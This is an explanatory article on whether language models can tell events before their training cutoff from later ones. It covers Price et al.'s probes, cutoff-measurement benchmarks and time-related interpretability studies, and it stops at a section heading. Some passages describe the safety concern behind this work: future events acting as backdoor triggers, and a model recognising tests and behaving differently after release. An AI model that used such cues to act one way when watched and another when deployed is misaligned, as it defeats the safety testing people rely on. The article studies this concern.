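# Sara Price et al. on whether language models represent past versus future events

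## The question and what the paper reported

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of documents. A model's training data contains little or no text written after a certain date, called its training cutoff. People keep using the model for months or years after that date, often to ask about things that have happened since. Any event after the cutoff is a future event for the model, even if the user already knows about it.

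Sara Price, Arjun Panickssery, Sam Bowman and Asa Cooper Stickland asked in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) whether language models can tell future events from past ones. (In this field, a backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input.) They ran prompting experiments, which examine what a model writes in response to a given text. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input rather than its words. Both methods indicated that models can distinguish past from future events, and the probes reached 90% accuracy. This account is based on the paper's abstract, so it gives no results by model, layer or prompt.

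Price et al. studied this for safety reasons, since a model that recognises data from after its training could behave differently once it is deployed to the public.

A probe can score well by sorting events by topic or wording, so the 90% figure does not settle whether the model represents past and future events differently. Weighing the evidence requires defining several terms and working out what a model would have to do to answer correctly.

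### Cutoffs and stages of training

A model's training cutoff is less clear-cut than a single date suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date at which a model's measured knowledge ends. To find the effective cutoff, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is higher when text is harder for a model to predict, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the one whose text the model predicts best.

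Sometimes the two dates agree. The Pile, an open collection of training text, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained only on the Pile best fit the versions from that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best fit versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to two causes. New crawls of the web bring in a lot of old text, and the tools that remove duplicates miss near-copies, so old versions of an article build up in the data.

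As of April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a training data cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025. For Claude Opus 4.7, both dates are January 2026. An event from October 2025 therefore falls before Sonnet 4.6's training cutoff, but the model may have seen little data about it. Events this close to the cutoff make poor test cases, because a wrong answer could come from thin data rather than a failure to tell past from future.

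Models also differ in which stages of training they have completed. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, then teaches it to follow instructions. Developers still work in roughly this order. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was pretrained on large datasets and then given substantial post-training, the general name for everything that turns a base model into an assistant.

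Base and fine-tuned models have to be asked questions differently. A fine-tuned model will usually answer "What year is it?" with a year. A base model continues the text, quite possibly with another question, so researchers have to write an opening that the answer would complete. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) prompted base models for a year with unfinished text that ended in words such as "The year is", and gave fine-tuned models a plain instruction.

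### Activations and linear probes

Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer while it reads a text. In the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), each layer holds 4,096 numbers per token in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. No single number has an obvious meaning to a person.

A linear probe is a simple linear model that learns to predict a label, such as a date, from activations. To build one for past and future events, a researcher would typically run a few thousand event descriptions through the language model and save the activations at the last token of each. The researcher then fits one weight per number, so that the score

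*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

comes out above zero for future events and below zero for past ones. Here the *a*s are activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Nothing in the language model changes during this fitting. The test comes afterwards, on descriptions that played no part in it: the researcher computes *s* for each and counts how often it falls on the right side of zero. At 90% accuracy it does so nine times in ten.

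Probing is useful because it doesn't depend on what a model writes. A probe may be able to recover an answer from a base model's activations even when the model handles a direct question badly. But the model may not use the information that the probe recovers. Gurnee and Tegmark note that their own probes' accurate predictions show that a date can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

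### Earlier work on situational awareness

The question has a history in research on situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what is being done with it. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues set three conditions for situational awareness: the model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, it can recognise which of these stages it is in, and it knows that all this applies to itself. They were concerned that a model might pass a safety test because it recognises the test, then behave differently after release. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots and tested whether the models could behave as described without having seen an example, but these experiments did not involve dates. An early version of the Situational Awareness Dataset, presented in *Towards a Situational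 Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* (2023), came closer to the question. One part tested whether models could recognise an input as likely to come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, testing or deployment, and only the most capable models did better than chance.

The date of an event is one clue to the stage, but it is mainly useful when the event happened after the training cutoff. Text about such an event almost certainly did not come from the training data, while text about an older event could have come from the training data or elsewhere.

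### Three ways to a right answer

A model that correctly sorts an event into past or future could do so by recalling when the event happened, detecting that the content is unfamiliar, or comparing the event's date with the year it treats as the present. These are different abilities that fail in different cases.

Gurnee and Tegmark give the example "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" from their collection of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. The headline is about the 2020 hajj, the yearly Muslim pilgrimage. In *Pilgrims arrive in Mecca for downsized hajj amid pandemic*, Batrawy (2020) reported for the Associated Press on 27 July that people were arriving for a drastically reduced version of an event that normally draws around 2.5 million. The correct answer is "future" for a model whose data ends in 2019 and "past" for one whose data ends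 in 2022.

Recall works well for the 2022 model. Its training data covers more than two years of writing about the hajj during the pandemic, so it may well date the headline to 2020. It might instead choose 2021, when Saudi Arabia again barred foreign pilgrims and capped attendance at 60,000, but it would still place the event in the past, since both years fall before its cutoff. The model hardly needs the year. If it recalls anything about an event, the event is probably past, because most of what people write about has already happened. The exceptions are scheduled events, such as elections, the Olympic Games and the hajj itself.

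The 2019 model has no record of the 2020 pilgrimage, but it has many years of reports on earlier ones. If "Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" triggers recall of those reports, the model will wrongly classify the event as past. Recall gives the right answer here only if the absence of a record counts as evidence that an event is in the future. That rule is risky because the model would also have no record of an obscure village festival from 1987, and would wrongly classify it as future.

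A model could classify headlines by how unfamiliar they are, without using dates. Oxford Languages' *Words of an unprecedented year* (2020) traces "social distancing", in the sense of keeping apart to slow an infection, to the early 21st century, but reports that it was relatively rare before 2020. Its use surged in March of that year, along with that of the adjective "socially distanced". For the 2019 model, the headline therefore combines a rare phrase with the unlikely news that a famously crowded gathering has shrunk. If the model labels hard-to-predict text "future", it will be right. The 2022 model has seen the phrase constantly and would find nothing in the headline hard to predict, so the same rule would lead it to answer "past", which is also correct.

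There is some evidence that a signal of this kind exists. Cheng and colleagues also measured monthly perplexity on *New York Times* articles for models whose web text ends around 2020, and it began rising early that year. But this pattern appears across about 500 articles a month, and any single headline may be no harder to predict than one from 2015. A model may also be unable to act on a signal that researchers can measure. In *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the largest OLMo 2 model judged whether its own answers were correct with roughly 80 to 84% accuracy on material from its training data, but only 53 to 55% on events from after it. A more basic problem is that text can be unfamiliar because it is strange rather than because it is new. An invented headline about pilgrims reaching Mecca on skis would be at least as hard to predict as a real headline about later events, even though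 it isn't about the future.

Comparison is the closest of the three to what people ordinarily mean by telling past from future. It is also the most demanding, because it requires both the event's date and the current date, and the headline contains neither. The 2022 model can recall that the event happened in 2020 and compare that with an assumed present of about 2022, which gives "past". If it assumed the present was 2019, it would answer "future" about an event that its training data covers in detail. The 2019 model has to find the event's date some other way. Adding "July 2020" under any headline would make the comparison easy, provided the model has a settled year to compare it with (van Adrichem and colleagues found that this year can depend on how it is measured).

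The label "future" depends on the model's training cutoff, not on today's date. A model with data up to 2019 might reasonably infer that people are using it some time after its training and that the year is probably 2021. It would then classify July 2020 as past. That could be a good guess about the current date, but the test would count it as an error.

All three abilities can lead the 2022 model to answer "past" on the original headline, so that answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The 2019 model is more informative, especially if one changes the text. For each ability, the table shows what the model would answer if it had only that ability and took the present to be 2019.

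| Text given to the 2019 model | Correct answer | Recall | Unfamiliarity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headline as printed | Future | "Past", if it matches earlier pilgrimages; otherwise no answer | "Future" | No answer, for want of a date |
| "Pilgrims Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", dated July 2020 | Future | "Past", if it matches earlier pilgrimages | "Past", since the wording is ordinary | "Future" |
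| A report of an obscure and peculiar village festival, dated 1987 | Past | No answer | "Future" | "Past" |

These cases are idealised. A real model could mix the abilities, and even a bare "2020" might be slightly unfamiliar to a model whose data ends in 2019, which would push the dated headline towards "future" for the wrong reason. The differences matter for the safety worry because a model that relies on strangeness would treat fiction and contrived test scenarios as if they came from after its training, while a model that relies on comparison could accept a false date in a prompt.

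## What models say about dates and events

To score a model's answers as past or future, a researcher has to know where the model's knowledge ends, because a wrong boundary can make recall look like prediction. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, showed models monthly snapshots of the US economy with the dates removed and asked for the month of each. One model appeared to correctly date 11 of 16 snapshots from after its cutoff. But more than half of the months in that window fell within the model's measured knowledge, and it correctly dated only 3 of the 8 snapshots that really came later.

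Developers' stated cutoff dates don't solve this, since they can differ from the effective cutoff and some developers publish none. Researchers have instead measured the effective cutoff by how well a model predicts text from each month or answers questions about that month.

### Measuring where knowledge ends

Cheng and colleagues used the first method. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) × [log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ] ),

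where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the last one belongs to token *N*. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest. The resulting effective cutoff applies to one resource only, so a model can have one for Wikipedia and another for news. The low point in perplexity is often shallow, and they advise treating it as a spread of dates.

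Versions older than 2023 made up over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data, which helps explain its early effective cutoff. Deliberately repeating text can make the cutoff later. The Pile contains its March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and when developers trained a model on the Pile without the repeats, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

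Perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also measures only how well a model predicts the wording of a text, and a model can do that without being able to answer a question about the text.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested models by their answers to questions about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 by hand. They looked for questions that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died, and rejected questions like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer.

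The scores, arranged by date, form a noisy series that drops somewhere. Pęzik and colleagues located the drop with an algorithm that divides the series into segments of similar scores. It applies a penalty for each split so that it doesn't split at every noisy patch. The algorithm chooses the number of splits itself, so it can find several boundaries for one model.

xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024, and the algorithm detected drops in its score at 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025. This fits xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. When the researchers asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023, a year too early (their summary table has October 2023). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was further off, giving its cutoff as September 2021 even though its answers got worse in September 2023 and Pęzik and colleagues list OpenAI's stated date as July 2024.

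Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, just before Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may reflect different phases of training, such as a first round of pretraining that ended in early 2023 and a lighter update later.

The early boundaries are less trustworthy than the late ones. In Price et al.'s results, 11 of the 35 models, from nine different developers, have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. It's unlikely that nine developers ended a training phase in the same week. The questions may get harder at that point, or the models may share web data that becomes sparser there. Grok-4 has no drop that month, so harder questions can't be the full explanation.

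The boundary also depends on the task. Jia gave models only a date, asked which way an economic outcome had gone, and found the last month for which each model regularly offered an answer. Of the seven models with an official cutoff, five had a last month three to eight months before it, one matched it, and one was a month later.

### Knowing and claiming to know

These methods locate a model's knowledge, but a model that can tell past from future should also be able to estimate roughly where its knowledge stops. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with a benchmark called FinDendro. It contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They built it for people who test financial forecasting on past data, where a model that remembers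 the outcome can appear to forecast well.

One of the facts is US consumer price inflation in June 2023, with the options 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The model meets it in three tasks:

- In the value question, it chooses one of the four figures.
- In the value and claim question, each figure appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, which makes eight options. One version asks the model to recall the figure and another asks it to predict the figure.
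- In the dated prediction, the prompt begins "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date." The rest is the same as the prediction version above.

The correct figure is 3.0%. A model that picks 3.4% and marks it as known is overconfident, and one that picks 3.0% but marks it as a guess may be underconfident. A correct answer on a single item could be luck, so the comparison needs many facts.

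It also needs controls, because a model could score well without remembering anything. One trick is to repeat the previous month's figure. That fails for June 2023, because inflation in May was 4.0% and the nearest option is 3.4%. It works for 47% of the numerical facts, though, so Qian and colleagues left those out of the accuracy score, which kept 1,007. Another trick is to say that the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged, which is right in 78% of months. They therefore averaged the accuracy for rises, cuts and unchanged rates, so that always answering "unchanged" earns only a third. Chance for the 1,340 controlled facts is then

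(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

The table shows results for the four largest models. "Knowledge ends" is the last quarter for which accuracy stays above the midpoint between chance and the model's 2015–2020 level. "Claims end" is the last quarter for which the model claims knowledge at least half as often as it does for 2015–2020.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct on facts it disclaims | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives | Developer's date |
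|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 answers 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claims to know only about 45% of them. Across all 2,226 facts, it claims to know 38%, so comparing that figure with the 76% would slightly overstate the gap.

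GPT-5 denies knowing 46% of the facts inside its knowledge window but still gets 75% of those right. After the window, it denies knowing practically all the facts and gets 33% right, slightly above chance. Using its claims to sort facts into past and future would classify nearly every future fact correctly, but only 54% of the past ones. A claim to know is therefore good evidence that a fact is in GPT-5's past, which fits the prompting result that Price et al. reported, but a denial is weak evidence either way.

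A model may deny knowing a share price because it isn't sure of it to the cent, yet remember it well enough to choose correctly among four options. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge is widest for share prices, where GPT-5 gets 59% right and claims to know 5%. For Federal Reserve decisions, which have only three possible outcomes, the two are close for all four models. Even a vague memory can spoil a test of forecasting, though. GPT-5 answered that it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then "guessed" the correct 55.51.

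Llama-3.3-70B has the opposite problem. Its accuracy falls to chance after mid-2021, but it keeps claiming knowledge until early 2023, and it still claims to know 22% of the facts from after its measured boundary. The mid-2021 date applies to exact financial figures, while on the news questions in LLMLagBench, the model's last drop comes in September 2023. A plausible explanation is that a big news story appears in thousands of articles within days, while an inflation figure or share price builds up mentions over years. Llama's claims may then reflect roughly which years its data covers, even where it never learned the particular number.

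Every FinDendro question includes a date, so a model could decide whether to claim to know a fact by comparing that date with a cutoff it has learned to state, without detecting that it lacks the fact. Qian and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and GPT-5's results fit it, since its claims stop at almost exactly the cutoff it gives when asked. But comparing dates can't be the whole explanation, because even among facts from the same period, all four models are more accurate on those they claim to know. The difference is 18 percentage points for GPT-5 and 39 for GPT-4o.

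The exact quarters are uncertain because they can depend on the threshold. With a looser threshold, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grows from one quarter to six, while Llama's gap stays at six or seven.

### What a declared date changes

In FinDendro, telling a model that today is 31 May 2023 mostly changes whether it claims prior knowledge of June, rather than its answer. If the model had a sense of the present, the answer might be expected to change too. When asked to predict, GPT-5 claims prior knowledge in 39% of its answers without a declared date and 1% with one, while its accuracy goes from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's claims fall from 63% to zero with no loss of accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rise from 37% to 46%.

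When given a date, GPT-5 labels 99% of its answers about events inside its knowledge window as predictions, and 82% of these are correct. For events after the window, its accuracy is 39%. The model labels its answers to fit the given date but still uses what it learned about the events in training.

A date in a prompt can even trigger a model's memories. Jia gave models real economic data under a false date, 66 months away from the true one, and asked for forecasts. If the false date fell in a crisis, such as late 2008, the forecasts tended to be gloomier. All six of the 2026 models in the study showed this effect.

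This doesn't seem to come from an inability to put events in order. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman gave models shuffled lists of US presidents and other events that the models already knew. GPT-4.1 correctly ordered 96% of the two-president lists, 36% of the ten-president lists and none of the 30-president lists. GPT-5 made no mistakes at any length at medium or high reasoning effort. But all of these events are in the past for the models, so ordering them requires comparing known dates with each other. A model could do that perfectly and still be poor at finding its cutoff, which requires knowing where the known dates run out.

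### Refusals, and the newest models

Developers differ in how they fine-tune models to say "I don't know", which makes a refusal hard to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff even if its pretraining data covered them, so they tracked refusals alongside scores. Grok-4's refusals rose from 6.5% to 77% at about the point where its scores fell, so its scores alone couldn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

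Models can also answer questions without knowing the answers. Google's small Gemma 3-4B refused only 12.6% of questions about events after its boundary, compared with 46.1% for the larger Gemma 3-27B. It scored nearly as low as the larger model on these questions, so its lower refusal rate wasn't a sign of knowledge. A forced choice, as in FinDendro's value question, avoids refusals but introduces guessing.

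FinDendro does not include the newest models. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, tested later ones, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, they wrote 200 four-option questions about Chinese and US markets. They then looked for the month in which a model's accuracy stopped falling and settled at a lower level.

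This was June 2026 for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose stated cutoffs are 30 April and 16 February respectively. OpenAI's dates therefore look cautious, but part of the difference comes from the definition. Sol's accuracy starts to fall after November 2025, so its stated cutoff is in the middle of the decline, and a method that marks the end of a decline will always give a late date. Estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 also vary with the method. Li and colleagues place its boundary in February 2025, the same month as Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge, while Jia places it four months earlier.

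These models still decline to answer many questions that they can get right. On questions from January to September 2026, Astra got 53.8% right when it had to choose, where chance is 25%. When it could also answer "IDK", it did so 96.4% of the time, although the instructions reserved that option for cases where it lacked the information to choose. It got 98.4% of the questions it did answer right.

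Some of those refusals were appropriate, because some of the questions were about events after Astra's boundary. But four of the nine months come before even its stated cutoff. If all its answers had been about those four months, it would still have declined more than 90% of the questions about them. An "IDK" from Astra is therefore almost useless as a sign that an event lies in its future.

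## What linear probes find in activations

A linear probe works from a model's activations, so the model's refusals don't affect it. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to look for dates in Llama 2, an older family of open models. Their data included 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. To keep mostly headlines about datable events, they took only those from the first ten pages of the print edition and from news desks such as Foreign, Politics and Obituaries, and dropped any with a question mark.

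### How a probe learns a date

Gurnee and Tegmark built their probes in the same way as a past/future probe, but with publication dates in place of the two labels. For one layer, the saved activations form a table *A* with a row for each headline, and the dates form a list *Y*. After setting some headlines aside for testing, they found the weights *W* with ridge regression, which chooses

*Ŵ* = argmin ( ‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖² ) = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*,

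where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term adds up the squared errors in the predicted dates. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit accidents of its training headlines. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. To choose it, they tested how well a fit to all but one of the training headlines predicted the one left out.

They scored the probes by

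*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the true date, *ŷ* the predicted one and *ȳ* the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that guesses the average date every time scores 0. On the test headlines, *R*² was 0.564 for the 7B model (7 billion parameters), 0.645 for the 13B and 0.746 for the 70B. If the headlines were evenly spread over the eleven years, these scores would mean a typical error of about 2.1 years for the smallest model and 1.6 for the largest. That is enough to tell 2011 from 2019, but far too coarse to place a headline before or after a particular month.

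A small neural network used as the probe scored 0.739 on the 70B model, no better than the linear probe. Asking the model for the date in the prompt also made little difference.

A probe could get these scores even if the activations had no chronological order. If the model had a separate signal for each year, the probe could learn from the labels which date to attach to each signal. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore removed one year at a time from the probe's training headlines and tested it on that year. For each test headline, they measured error as the share of headlines whose predicted dates fell closer to the true date than its own prediction did, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose only from 0.182 to 0.200 when the year was missing from training, which suggests that the activations have some chronological order.

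The removed years were missing only from the probe's training data. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so it had very probably read about the events in all the headlines. Most of the removed years also fell between years that the probe had seen, whereas a future event lies beyond the last year that a model has read about. The study shows that a linear model can decode dates, but not that Llama 2 marks events as past or future.

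Newer evidence suggests that ordering texts by date is harder outside the range of the known dates. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They subtracted the embeddings of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, then ranked other texts by their position along it. On news from May 2020 to October 2025, this method ordered the days between the chosen examples well but failed for days outside them. Feuerstein and colleagues attribute the failure to gradual changes in what the news is about, which give each period its own axis. The method still recovered the order when they masked years, events and people's names, though they call that result preliminary.

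### Whether models use the dates

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama 2 uses what the probes decode by looking for single neurons whose weights resembled a probe's. The activation of one neuron in the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences about a famous song, film and book that ended with "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activation at different values. Changing the value could change the predicted decade for all three works.

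They also set two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten passages where each change hurt the model's predictions most. Most of these passages are about pop music, and the next token is part of a year in only two of the twenty. They had searched articles about places and entertainment, which partly explains the music. Still, the neurons seem to do something broader or messier than store dates.

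Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. They used facts that change, such as who was president of South Korea in 1999, 2004 or 2009. For each connection inside the model, they measured

*S* = log *p*(correct answer, full model) − log *p*(correct answer, connection removed),

so a high *S* means that the answer depends on that connection. In Llama-2-7b-chat, two heads kept appearing for facts tied to a year but not for constant facts, such as the colour inside a fruit.

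Switching off both heads lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 29.7% to 25.6% for the year-dependent facts, but only from 61.8% to 61.7% for the constant ones. In Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, switching off one head lowered the average for year-dependent facts from 35.4% to 26.0%. The heads also responded, more weakly, to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't depend on digits alone. In one case, adding a head's output from other prompts corrected an answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev.

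This is better evidence than a probe can give that the model uses the information, and it fits with the direction that van Adrichem and colleagues found by intervening on a year in the prompt. But Llama-2-7b-chat kept most of its ability without the two heads, so other parts must contribute. The task also only involved choosing among facts from 1999 to 2009 when given the year, so a model could do it well without being able to tell that an event is after its cutoff.

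### Familiarity without dates

A model might instead separate past from future by whether something appeared in its training data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested this in *Fresh in Memory*. They took 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf" that no model could have seen before, and wrote questions and answers about details such as each person's birth and work. They divided the names into six similar groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. A person from the 1st century BC could be in any group, so calendar dates did not indicate the training order.

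After fine-tuning, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model about each name in a form it had not seen in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and saved the activations before it answered. A probe trained on 80% of the names in the first and last of the six groups correctly sorted over 90% of the remaining names in those groups. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart. When they instead trained the model on all six groups shuffled together, probes scored 50%, which is chance.

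The model could also learn to report this information. After fine-tuning on two groups in turn, it was trained to say which group a name came from, and it was right for 79.8% of the names left out of that extra training. It remains unclear whether a model would use the information without such training.

The average activations for the six groups of names lay roughly along a line in the order of training. The groups fell in the same order along an axis drawn only between names the model had seen and names it hadn't. Retraining the model on an old group moved that group to the recent end. Training on one group for fifteen passes instead of five also moved it toward the recent end, so the axis reflects both how recently and how much the model trained on a name.

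On this axis, unseen names are at one end, next to those learned longest ago, and the newest names are at the other. In one version of the axis, names from the first group eventually became indistinguishable from unseen ones. If events followed the same pattern, a future event would look most like events the model had learned long ago or barely learned, and least like those it had learned last. A probe that relied on this signal could easily mistake an obscure event from 1987 for a future one.

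The model's confidence explains some of the probe's accuracy, but not most of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the probe works because recent names produce larger activations or more confident answers. They computed six statistics of the activations, including their overall size, and seven of the model's output, including its uncertainty. For each set, they discarded names until the early and late groups had matching combinations of values, then trained a new probe on the remaining names and compared it with one trained on an equally small random sample. Matching reduced accuracy more than random discarding did at only two or three of the last ten token positions. Other measures of uncertainty, taken from twenty sampled continuations, accounted for several percentage points of accuracy at most of the positions.

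These results come from fine-tuning models of at most 8 billion parameters on rather formulaic data. They show that a probe can detect how familiar information is to a model and how recently the model learned it, without relying on dates, but they don't show how strong that signal is for real news.

### What 90% accuracy could mean

The probes in Price et al. could have reached 90% accuracy by decoding dates or by detecting that events were unfamiliar to the model. They could also have used topics and names that are common in one period and rare in another, in which case a classifier trained on the text alone could do nearly as well.

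A classifier can separate older texts from newer ones using only their words. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined tests of membership inference, the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. One such test, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as seen and pages about events from 2023 onwards as unseen. Das and colleagues trained a classifier on the words in these pages, without any language model. It recognised 94.7% of the older pages while wrongly accepting 5% of the newer ones, so it was about 95% accurate on each class, compared with the probes' 90%. The best published method that used a language model recognised 43.2% of the older pages at the same error rate. In a similar check, *SoK* (2024) found that the most useful words were mainly years.

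WikiMIA is easy because at least six years separate its two classes. When Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, their word-based method caught only 2.7% of the older papers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even with this one-month gap, March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference template. A wider gap also helps methods that use a model. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), a score where 0.5 is chance rose from 0.723 to 0.795 when the unseen papers came from June 2023 instead of August 2020.

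Tests of a past/future probe should therefore include events from just before and just after the model's training cutoff. But these events are also the most likely to be mislabeled, because the effective cutoff is uncertain.

Dates are hard to separate from topics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Years close together in time appear together more often, and this association fades with the gap Δ*x* roughly as exp(−Δ*x*/σ), where σ sets how fast. They proved that this pattern makes the numbers for successive years change smoothly, so a linear probe can decode the year. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied embeddings of this kind to Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures. Embeddings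 for the figures' Wikipedia entries matched Llama-2-7B at predicting the year of death. Where language models did better than simple embeddings, they mostly got the century right more often and were little better at ordering people within it, and placing an event before or after a training cutoff requires that finer ordering.

Several controls could separate the explanations. The table shows what should happen to a probe that relies on only one kind of information. In the first row, the researcher trains a probe on a model whose data ends in 2019, using headlines from just before and after that point. They then train a new probe on a model whose data runs to 2022, using the same headlines and labels.

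| Control | Dates | Unfamiliarity | Topics and names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same headlines and labels, model with a later cutoff | Works at least as well | Falls towards chance | Works about as well |
| Texts from one month, only half of them in the model's training data | Chance | Works | Chance |
| Test headlines that share no topics or names with the probe's training headlines | Works | Works | Falls towards chance |

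The first control requires comparable models with different cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared several models trained on historical text, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Each model's prediction error began to rise around its own cutoff, so at least part of that signal depends on the model and not just on the texts. However, the study did not probe activations.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, used the second control when training their probe. They collected texts that a model had not seen, fine-tuned the model on a random half, and trained the probe to distinguish the two halves. The probe detected training data better than earlier methods. But the final tests, which included WikiMIA, again compared older seen texts with newer unseen ones, so some of the probe's success could still come from the texts'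 different periods.

Das and colleagues tried something like the third control on a set of book extracts. When no author appeared in both the training and the test data, their word-based classifier's score fell from 91.4% to 80.3%, where 50% is chance. Names and other habits of particular authors had helped the classifier, but it could still separate old books from new ones by their vocabulary.

Researchers could also probe past events that the model doesn't know. A probe that relied on unfamiliarity would tend to classify these events as future, while one that relied on dates in the text would classify them as past. To find such events, researchers could use *FutureBench* (2026), which asks models about 1,827 events from before their cutoffs and records which ones each model can answer questions about.

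### How often a flag would be right

A probe with 90% accuracy can still be wrong most of the time when it flags an event as future. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of past events and 90% of future ones, and 10 of 1,000 headlines come from after the cutoff. It would correctly flag 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flag 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8%, would be right. A rule that labelled every headline "past" would be 99% accurate on the same set but would identify none of the future events.

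If a share *q* of the headlines comes from after the cutoff, the share of flags that are right is

0.9*q* / (0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)).

This reaches a half when one headline in ten is from the future, and 90% when half of them are.

Several headlines from the same day would give much stronger evidence than one. If 1% of days are after the cutoff and the probe's errors are independent, a day with three out of three headlines flagged would be after the cutoff about 88% of the time. But headlines from one day often cover the same story, and an unusual story could produce three false alarms at once.

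## Whether a model has one consistent present

To sort events by comparing dates, a model needs some year to treat as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for that year in models' grammar and in their answers to direct questions. After fine-tuning, the two methods usually agree to within a year, but changing the year that a model states mostly doesn't change the year its grammar implies.

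### Two measures of the current year

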